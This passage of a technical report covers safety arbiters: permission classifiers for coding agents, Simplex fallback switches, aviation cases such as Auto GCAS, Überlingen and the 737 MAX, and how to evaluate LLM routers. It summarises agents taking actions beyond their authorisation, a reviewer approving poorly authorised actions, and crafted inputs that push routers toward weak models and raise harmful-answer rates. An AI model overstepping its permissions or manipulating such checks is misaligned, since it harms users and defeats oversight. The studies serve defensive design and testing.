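Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in the results of earlier commands. The user would have known these rules, but no checker could have. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again, wrong approvals fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and wrong blocks fell from 10–42 percent to 2–3 percent. Using stronger models did not consistently reduce errors. Some errors remained because Codex's reviewer approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that they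 could do only limited damage.

Checkers can also fail to know what a command will do, since the same command may be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and reports the effects to a language model. If the model blocks the command, the system discards the copy. They tested it on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but only one was dangerous. The model blocked 62 percent of the harmless tasks without the report and 1 percent with it. With the report, it also stopped the harmful command in 84 percent of the dangerous tasks. The copy has no network access, because the system cannot reverse effects outside it, such as a message already sent.

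### Why most blocks are false alarms

Dangerous actions are rare, so most of the actions that even an accurate classifier blocks are safe. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. The classifier blocks 89 of these and about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 89 of the 489 blocked actions, or 18 percent, are dangerous, and 11 dangerous actions still run.

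| Frequency of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions blocked per 100,000 | Safe actions blocked per 100,000 | Blocks that are true catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 890 | 396 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89 | 400 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 400 | 2% |

The frequencies are invented, and the two error rates come from different tests of different versions of the classifier. The result depends far more on the false-block rate than on the catch rate. If the classifier caught 83 percent of dangerous actions, as it did among the 52 real ones, the middle row would fall only from 18 to 17 percent. If it blocked 10 percent of safe actions, the lowest rate Yang and colleagues found on their incomplete requests, fewer than 1 percent of the actions it blocked would be dangerous.

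Blocking can be worthwhile even when few of the blocked actions are dangerous. The middle row has about 4.5 needless blocks for each dangerous action stopped, so blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually makes the agent try once more, while a dangerous action may destroy a week's work.

If every action the classifier blocked went to a person, they would answer 489 requests instead of 100,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. But they would also learn that the classifier is usually wrong when it blocks an action, and might start approving these requests by habit too. Having the agent first look for another way to do the task avoids many of these requests.

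The false-block rate of 0.4 percent explains the limits on repeated blocks. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to collect 20 false blocks, and three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent. When three blocks in a row do occur, it is usually because the classifier lacks a fact about the project, which a person can supply, or because the agent keeps attempting something dangerous.

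### Choosing what the person approves

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people engage with plans. A plan is also a good place to state limits that the classifier could not guess. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them in 384 runs.

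A programmer can require approval for a few named actions, such as sending code to a shared repository, and leave the rest to auto mode. The list has to be short. A third group in Yan's study set its own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40 percent of all such actions, less than the people who were asked to approve each action individually.

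Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. It recommends that organisations use a fixed rule to block any action that must never run. The rule applies before the classifier, and neither the user nor the classifier can override it.

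## Using a simple, verified switch with a safe fallback

A fixed rule that blocks named actions is easier to trust than a classifier, because anyone can check what the rule does. Engineers of aircraft and robots handle fallible arbiters in a similar way. Their arbiter only tests whether a simple, well-tested fallback agent could still rescue the system, rather than estimating which agent is better. Engineers can prove such a test correct, so it does not need another arbiter to check it.

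### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. The design, called Simplex, began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a simple example, sorting a list. A fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but engineers have proved a slow one correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the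 fast program does, and would still be correct if a person took that program's place.

A command to a vehicle rarely allows such a check, because the right command may be unknown. Simplex therefore tests where the command would lead. It has a capable but unproven controller, a proven fallback controller, and a switch between them. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
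2. The switch calculates which states the system could reach by the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If the fallback could recover from all of those states, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
4. If the fallback could not recover from one of them, it takes over immediately, while it still can.

Control engineers use the term *region of attraction* for the set of states from which the fallback can recover. A system that starts inside this region stays there while the fallback controls it. The switch allows a command from the other agent only if the system will still be inside the region at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over while the system is still in a state it can handle.

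The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle. The unproven agent can also be a person. In Sha's example, a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to keep the patient safe however often they press it.

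The fallback can be worse than the capable controller at almost everything, and may only be able to stop the vehicle. The two controllers do not need to be complementary in the earlier sense, and the switch works without the performance estimates that learned switching policies depend on.

### The last safe moment to brake

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed *v*, and the fallback's only action is to brake. The brakes start to work after a delay *t* and then slow the vehicle at a constant rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

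*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect and 40 metres while braking, for a total of 50 metres. At 40 metres a second it needs 180 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The switch has to act before the vehicle is within 50 metres of the wall. If the switch checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks, so a vehicle 51 metres away at one check will be 49 metres away at the next, which is too close. At a steady speed, the switch therefore has to act at any distance below 52 metres.

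The capable controller might also speed up the vehicle before the brakes take effect. If the vehicle can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it could travel 12.4 metres and reach 21.2 metres per second in the 0.6 seconds of waiting and delay. Braking from that speed takes another 44.9 metres, so the last safe distance is 57.3 metres.

A vehicle approaching at 20 metres a second might be 58 metres from the wall at one check and 56 at the next. The switch leaves the capable controller in charge at 58 metres and gives control to the fallback at 56. If the vehicle has not sped up, it stops 6 metres from the wall. The switch needs only simple arithmetic on the distance and speed, and it works the same way whether the controller has a software fault or has misclassified the wall as a road.

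### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate. The calculation assumes a dry road, where braking takes 40 metres. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 metres per second squared, braking takes 50 metres, and a vehicle that switches at 56 metres hits the wall at 5.7 metres a second.

The switch also relies on its sensors. If the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, the fallback takes over when the vehicle is 46 metres from the wall. Even on a dry road, the vehicle then hits the wall at 6.3 metres a second.

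The fallback must also be safe where the system operates. Stopping is safe in an empty yard but may cause a collision on a motorway, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Sha also requires that faults in the unproven software cannot corrupt the switch or the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it keeps working under every fault the designers have assumed could occur.

A designer can allow for uncertainty by switching earlier, but the fallback may then take over when it isn't needed. To allow for both a wet road and a 10-metre sensor error, the switch in the example would have to act at 79 metres, even when the road is dry and the sensor is accurate. If the capable controller normally starts braking at 70 metres, the fallback would take over on every approach before the capable controller could begin its smoother braking.

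A more accurate estimate of the region recovers some of this space. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate the region while a robot is running, using its current context, and choose among several fallback controllers. In the braking example, a reliable way to detect a wet road would let the switch wait until 67 metres whenever the road was dry. However, this would make the switch more complicated by adding another sensor or calculation that can be wrong.

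### Standards and learned controllers

The aviation industry has turned this design into a standard. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, covers what it calls run-time assurance. It was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft and is still the active version. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor decides when to switch, and a switch passes on the output of either the unproven function or a recovery function.

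The standard separates an outer limit, which the system must never cross, from an inner limit, which triggers the recovery function when crossed. In the braking example, the outer limit is the wall and the inner one is the 57.3-metre threshold. The designer has to account for all the time between them, including the time to detect the problem, switch, start the recovery function and complete the recovery.

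A safety system protects only where its monitor can detect trouble and its recovery function can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works at any height but its parachute needs 50 metres to open, the drone has no protection below 50 metres. The standard requires designers to calculate this coverage and use the system only within it. It also recommends that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not use the safety system to make up for a badly designed controller.

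A major attraction of this design for learned controllers is that the manufacturer can change the unproven function after certification with little change to the approval. A company could retrain a neural network without proving the new version safe, as long as the monitor and the recovery function still covered everything the network might do.

Researchers have begun to test this. Jäger and colleagues used Simplex on a mobile robot with a controller trained to imitate examples, and report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes two other systems with deep-learning controllers, and notes that designers have to create a new switching rule for each system. Instead of proving the network safe, designers therefore have to find the safe region, which is easier only if they understand the physics well.

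For complicated systems, the switch can use *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the system could enter in the next few moments. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that do this quickly enough to guide switching during operation. Another approach, Neural Simplex, reduces the number of takeovers by having the safe controller send limited information to the learned one, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception, where the safe state is harder to measure than the distance to a wall.

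### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses the same design to take control from human pilots. A disoriented or unconscious pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Air Force News Agency's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) counts 34 such crashes of F-16 fighters between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. In September 2014, the Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS.

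ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as an example in its standard, with the pilot as the unproven function and an autopilot as the fallback. The system monitors the aircraft's state and leaves the pilot in control until a crash into the ground is imminent. The autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre, and the pilot gets control back once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that took over early would interfere with their work. The main protection against this is waiting until the last moment, and an automatic system can wait longer than a warning. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second and needs 200 metres to pull up. An automatic system can act at 200 metres, but a warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at 400 metres, when many pilots would already be about to pull up. The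 pilot can also override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog.

Test flights finished in 2010. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were typical of real emergencies, the statistical rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560, with 95 percent confidence.

In the latest official count, given in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS, which it helped to develop, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count had 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. These figures depend on a judgement that each pilot would not have recovered alone, but they are plausible because such crashes used to kill nearly two F-16 pilots a year.

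Auto GCAS suits the method unusually well because the ground does not move, engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls, and an unnecessary pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from danger.

### Überlingen: two conflicting orders

Avoiding another aircraft is harder because its pilots are also making decisions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

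| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

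The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. On the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, so the Tupolev descended too.

The BFU found that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also acted. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. The danger arose because two systems were in charge of the same decision and the controller had no reliable way to learn what TCAS had advised.

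The rules did not settle whether the pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. TCAS's designers assumed that crews would always follow its advice, but the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. A spokesman for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, said in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) that its rules gave the pilot in command full authority to choose. BFU called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed them among the causes of the accident. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated having only one controller on duty during quiet hours at night. On the night of the accident, maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen.

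In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO gave TCAS priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. ASTM's later standard addresses the same problem inside a single aircraft. Its switch must always have exactly one source of output, and if several monitors disagree, another component must choose between their recommendations.

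### The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

Clear priority does not help if the system with priority acts on false information. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces much of the accident to software called MCAS.

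Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. When the nose was too high in manual flight, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On flight 610, the active sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it wasn't too high.

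The pilots could oppose MCAS, but not easily. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the electric motor from moving the stabiliser nose-down, but Boeing had designed the system so that this did not work while MCAS was operating. The pilots could also move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column, but this reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. Two other switches turned off the electric motor, but the manuals did not mention MCAS, and several other false warnings caused by the same sensor made the problem harder to identify.

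The captain kept control for a time by repeatedly correcting the stabiliser. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They turned off the motor and landed safely, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find that solution.

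Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The first design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, but did not simulate a false activation of that size, and judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. Two uncorrected activations were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Because Boeing rated a false activation as "major" rather than "hazardous", its procedures did not require the more detailed analysis that could have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

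In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after similar problems, killing 157 people, and authorities grounded the MAX worldwide, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported.

MCAS, though not a Simplex switch, shows that a simple trigger is not enough to make an automatic intervention safe. Braking too early delays a vehicle, and pulling up too early usually takes an aircraft away from the ground, but a false activation of MCAS pushed the aircraft towards the ground. A designer therefore has to check what the intervention does when nothing is wrong, as well as whether it works in an emergency. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the 21-degree difference, and ASTM's standard requires consistency checks on all data before they reach the monitor.

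### Why the method does not suit writing or advice

Simplex needs a state that sensors can measure, a boundary around the safe states, a way to predict the next state, and a fallback that works anywhere inside the boundary. Advice in words usually has none of these. If someone asks a language model whether to stop taking a prescribed drug, the same reply may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so no measurement of the text can separate safe replies from unsafe ones. The harm also depends on what the reader does next, which no equation like the one for braking can predict.

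There may be no safe fallback either. Even refusing to answer can harm a person who needs urgent treatment. A simpler model with a list of approved replies might send everyone to a doctor, which is poor advice for someone who has already seen one and misunderstood the instructions. Sha's sorting system avoids such problems because a program can check every answer completely, but no comparable check exists for a letter or an essay.

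An arbiter can have another language model judge the reply, but that judgement can also be wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) contrasts runtime shields, which usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, with its own system for approving changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The approval system can strictly enforce a procedure for accepting changes, but its assessment of whether a change makes sense is probabilistic and depends on calibration.

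The method still works for the parts of an agent's task that have a measurable limit. If an agent has a budget of $500, has spent $430 and proposes to spend another $90, a switch can block the purchase after one addition. If every payment has to pass through the switch, the agent cannot spend more than $500 however badly it reasons, though it can still waste all of it on things nobody needs.

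## Testing an arbiter and monitoring it in use

A spending limit is easy to verify because anyone can repeat the addition. Most arbiters act on estimates of which agent will do better, and only a test can show how good those estimates are. The test has six steps:

1. Run both agents on the same cases and grade every answer.
2. Divide the cases into three sets: one for building the arbiter, one for choosing its threshold and the best single agent, and one for the final test.
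3. On the final set, compare the arbiter with the best single agent and with a random allocation that costs the same.
4. Repeat the comparison at several thresholds and plot accuracy against cost.
5. Count the wrong allocations in each direction.
6. Break the results down by kind of case and by group of people.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that how designers measure success matters as much as how they collect the answers. Human votes are a weak basis for a test because they are biased towards good writing.

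On the plot, a straight line joins the points for each agent working alone, and random allocations fall on that line. An arbiter is useful only at thresholds where its curve is above the line.

### Choosing a fair baseline

The tester has to choose the best single agent using different cases from those in the final test. Otherwise the tester picks the agent that happened to do best on the test cases, and compares the arbiter with a choice that nobody could have made in advance.

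In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much this matters for routers that try to avoid harmful answers. They used 393 harmful requests that 44 language models had answered, and tested each router on categories of request missing from its training data. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer. For the two smaller pool sizes, this share is an average over many pools of models.

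| Models to choose from | Best model, chosen on the test data | Best model, chosen on the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router performs worse than the model chosen with hindsight but better than the one chosen fairly. Even the fair comparison makes the router look somewhat better than it is, because in at least 82 percent of the pools it sent every test request to the same model as the fair baseline, and most of its gain came from occasionally settling on a better single model.

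When Bhatti and Vaddina split the same requests at random, hindsight added only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories were new. A random split is therefore a poor test of how an arbiter will handle unfamiliar requests. A better test holds back entire categories, hospitals or months.

The baseline should also have the same information as the arbiter. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tests a router that chooses a model based on the question and the number of tokens the model may use. One of its baselines picks the best model for each token limit, regardless of the question. The router closed 14.1 percent of the gap between this baseline and the oracle, and that gain comes from reading the question.

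Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small language models on four sets of 200 to 300 questions. On one set, the oracle scored 9.7 points more than the best single model. After they accounted for having picked the best model using the same questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap was 1.6 to 18.1 points. The best router gained 1.4 points, or about four questions in 300. Across the four sets, the best routers closed 7.5 to 14.4 percent of the gap, and the data were not enough to establish that any of the main routers beat the best single model.

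### Counting errors in both directions

An overall score doesn't show how many errors the arbiter corrected and how many it introduced. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the arbiter switched from A to B on 60 cases that only B got right and on 30 that only A got right. If its switches were no better than chance, those 90 cases would split at least this unevenly about 0.2% of the time. A split of 6 to 3 has the same ratio, but chance would produce one at least that uneven about half the time.

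Cases that both agents get right need a separate count, because sending one to the more expensive agent wastes money even though the answer is right. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) warns against scoring a router by how often it picks "the winner", because several models often tie for the best answer, which makes the label arbitrary. It recommends measuring how much worse the chosen answer was than the best one available.

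### A good average that hides a harmful pattern

Suppose a company replaces a strong model with a router that costs half as much. It tests both on 1,000 requests, 50 of which ask for help with something dangerous and should be refused.

| Kind of request | Number | Good responses, strong model alone | Good responses, router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 855 | 874 |
| Dangerous | 50 | 48 | 30 |
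| All | 1,000 | 903 | 904 |

The router does slightly better overall and saves half the money, but it gives 20 dangerous answers instead of two. An arbiter can also improve overall results while making them worse for one group of patients or customers, as in the hate-speech experiment where an arbiter treated African-American English less fairly than either agent did.

Ordinary traffic contains too few rare cases to measure precisely how an arbiter handles them. If 50 dangerous requests give a measured refusal rate of 60 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent. A tester can add several hundred more dangerous requests, then give each one less weight in the overall average so that the average still reflects ordinary traffic.

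### Why live logs mislead

Once the arbiter is in use, its logs contain only the chosen agent's result, so nobody sees what the other agent would have done. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out a similar gap in votes that compare answers from two models, because people compare only some of the possible pairs.

The results missing from the logs, those of the agent that wasn't chosen, are not a random sample. Suppose a router sends 600 easy requests to a cheap model, which gets 95 percent right, and 400 hard ones to a strong model, which gets 80 percent right. The cheap model looks better in the logs, but the strong model would have got 98 percent of the easy requests right, and the cheap model only 40 percent of the hard ones. If a manager trusted the logs and sent everything to the cheap model, overall accuracy would fall from 89 to 73 percent.

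Comparing the models on similar requests removes this bias only if both models received some of those requests. A router that always sends hard requests to the strong model produces no evidence of how the cheap model handles them, however long it runs.

### Giving both agents a random share

The remedy is to send a small random share of cases to both agents. The user still gets the answer the arbiter chose, and the other answer is only recorded. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per request and the strong one 20, doing this for 5 percent of requests in the example adds about 7 percent to the bill. To find out which agent is better, graders need to check only the cases where the answers differ, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong.

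When only one agent can act, as in driving, the arbiter has to give some cases to the agent it would not have chosen. That agent is probably the worse choice, so designers should limit this to situations where a mistake does little harm. Dang and colleagues' arbiter makes such random choices for the same reason.

The analyst then has to allow for how rarely each choice occurred. If 5 percent of hard requests go to the cheap model at random, each one stands for 20. A *doubly robust* estimate combines this weighting with a prediction. For every request, it starts with the predicted chance that the cheap model is right. If the cheap model actually answered, it adds

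(result − prediction) / *p*

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the chance that the request went to the cheap model.

Suppose the prediction for each of the 400 hard requests is 0.5, which is too high. The cheap model receives 20 of them and gets eight right. Each of those eight counts as 10.5, each of the 12 wrong answers as −9.5, and each of the other 380 requests as 0.5. The total is 160, or 40 percent of 400, which is the correct figure. With only 20 answers, the estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 19 and 64 percent.

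Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, tested this kind of correction on a benchmark of 44,241 prompts and 13 models. They simulated a live log by keeping one model's result for each prompt, with more accurate models more likely to be kept. When price did not matter, a standard router trained on this log scored 66.9 out of 100. Their best method, which uses the doubly robust estimate, scored 85.0, and a router trained on every model's results scored 86.0. The simulated log was unusually favourable because every model had at least a 3 percent chance of handling any prompt, whereas many real routers never send some kinds of request to some models.

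Some products use both sources of data. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that learns from every model's results before launch. Its operators can then freeze it or let it keep learning from the results of the models it chooses.

### Experts whose skill drifts

An arbiter can get worse without any change to its own software, because the requests may change or a provider may replace one of the models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* reports that RouteLLM's routers work on new pairs of models without retraining, but less well when the quality gap between the new models follows a different pattern.

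People's accuracy also changes over the course of a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. This means that the radiologists wrongly recalled about 17 of every 100 healthy women in the early morning and about 28 in the late morning. An arbiter with a fixed estimate of a radiologist's skill would defer to the radiologist too little in the early morning and too much later on.

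One arbiter uses when a case arrives and whether the expert's last reviewed answer was right. Tests of it used small photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell. For the photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy followed that of three real people over a session.

| Expert | Fixed view of the expert | Arbiter that tracks drift |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
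| Person 2 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Person 3 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The researchers also replayed 200 real answers from each person and found similar gains, although the gain for the third person was too small to distinguish from chance. On hate speech, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The X-ray results improved too, but the researchers had exaggerated the drift in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart.

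Most of the benefit came from the pattern over time. When the arbiter for the photographs received no feedback on the expert's answers, it lost at most 0.4 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the gain from a timetable based on past records. Feedback matters more when the expert has an unusually bad day, but the arbiter receives it only for cases it defers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether a tired expert has recovered, which is another use for the random share.

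### Routers that collapse onto one model

Routers can also choose the most expensive model more often as their budget grows. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers on RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models. With a generous budget, several routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4. An oracle that picked the cheapest model that gave the best answer used GPT-4 for fewer than 20 percent of requests.

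In these tests, the budget is a ceiling on the price of each request. The router rules out models above the ceiling and picks the one with the highest predicted quality from the rest, regardless of price. If it predicts a 91 percent chance of success for GPT-4 and 90 percent for a model at a twentieth of the price, it picks GPT-4. Such choices are common because models at different prices gave equally good answers to 94.7 percent of RouterBench's requests.

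Moslem and Kelleher describe an earlier account that blamed this problem on small prediction errors when models are nearly tied. Lai and colleagues later found that random errors alone favour the expensive model only half the time. Adding a small bonus for models with better overall records raised this to 79.3 percent. They then split trained routers' scores into each model's average and the part that depended on the request. The averages produced nearly all of the preference for expensive models, which fits the earlier finding that routers mostly learn which models are good overall.

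The averages help when one model is better, so removing them is a poor solution. Lai and colleagues instead trained a router, EquiRouter, to rank models by quality and prefer the cheaper one when quality is equal or nearly equal. They report better cost efficiency on four benchmarks.

A collapse is easy to spot by counting the requests sent to each model, without grading any answers. If 300 requests in 1,000 normally go to the strong model, a count of 360 is about four standard deviations too high. Either a faulty router or harder requests could cause this, so the next step is to look at the sample that both models answered.

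### Routers that pass an audit and then break their commitments

A company may promise that its router will answer a minimum share of requests and stay within a maximum error rate. The obvious policy is to test many routers and deploy the cheapest one that meets both limits. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this policy on 19 groups of tasks from RouterBench. They built the routers with 20 percent of the data, audited them on another 20 percent, and used the remaining 60 percent to represent later traffic. They repeated this with 20 different splits and six pairs of limits.

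| Rule for deploying a router | How often a router was deployed | Deployed routers that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that meets both limits | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Chosen on separate data, then audited | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Must beat both limits by 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Must beat both limits by 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P, the researchers' method | 85.8% | 0.7% |

The deployed routers that failed missed a limit by 3.2 percentage points on average. The later traffic came from the same tasks as the audit, so luck and selection are enough to explain these failures without any change in the requests. A router with a true error rate of 31 percent will pass an audit of 200 answers with a limit of 30 percent about four times in ten. Cheap routers tend to be close to the limits, so choosing the cheapest one that passes often means choosing one that passed by luck.

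MARC-P estimates the uncertainty in each router's audit results and requires a 5-point margin on top of it. Among the cheaper routers that qualify, it gives priority to those furthest inside the limits. The routers it selected cost more to run. A plain 10-point margin did almost as well and is easier to explain to auditors.

### Manipulated requests

Audits of ordinary traffic do not cover people who try to fool the router. A user might want the strong model at the cheap model's price, or a competitor might want to run up the company's bill. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found that specially crafted text could make a router treat a simple request as a hard one. On four open-source routers, this text raised the share of requests sent to the strong model from 43–81 percent to 88–100 percent. The answers were generally no worse, and they improved on school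 mathematics because the strong model was much better at it.

Commercial routers varied in how well they resisted the crafted inputs. On Unify, the inputs raised the cost of 72 questions by a factor of 1.7. On OpenRouter, some raised it more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25, while others had no effect. NotDiamond was more resistant, sending 15 to 21 percent of the requests meant for the weak model to the strong one.

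Manipulating a router into choosing the weak model does more direct harm. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four kinds of router with GPT-4o as the strong model. In the worst case, an attack cut the score on 100 mathematics problems from 38 to 15, about what the weak model scored alone. With the same router, the share of 250 harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer rose from 43 to 73 percent. The same attack hardly changed another router's results, but a different attack cut that router's mathematics score from 33 to 26 and raised its share of harmful answers from 40 to 51 percent.

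A simple filter for unnatural text initially caught 97 percent of the manipulated requests to one router and wrongly flagged 3 percent of normal ones. After Shafran and colleagues adapted their inputs to the filter, it caught none at the same setting. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that caught over 99 percent of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5 percent of normal requests. If one request in 1,000 is manipulated, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent means about 25 false alarms for each attack caught. Sending flagged requests to a default model would do less damage than rejecting them.

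Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often. An attacker can avoid detection by opening many accounts, but a cap on total spending would still limit the loss.

### Harmful requests sent to weaker models

A router can create a safety problem even when nobody is attacking it. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave 50 harmful requests to three routers trained on preferences between answers. The routers sent 4, 8 and 48 percent of these requests to the strong model. Random routing would have sent about half. The same routers sent 92 to 100 percent of simple programming questions to the strong model, although the weak one could answer them equally well.

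In the main test, the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the undisguised harmful requests, while the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every one. One of two commercial routers from Amazon sent 10 percent of the harmful requests to its stronger model, and the other sent 69 percent.

Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data leads routers to send harmful requests to the weak model. Of the 48 harmful requests that one router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. They did not label the whole dataset by topic, so this remains a hypothesis.

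Training on preferences could cause the problem because people often find a refusal less satisfying. If they vote for a weak model that complied over a strong one that refused, the router learns that the weak model is better at such requests. Price can have the same effect when a harmful request is short and simply worded. A router that estimates difficulty then predicts that both models can handle the request and picks the cheaper one, because its utility formula includes success and price but not harm.

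A designer can penalize harmful answers, or use a separate check that sends suspicious requests to the safest model before the router considers price. The designer then has to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers when testing the router. In Bhatti and Vaddina's pool of 44 models, the model with the lowest rate of harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

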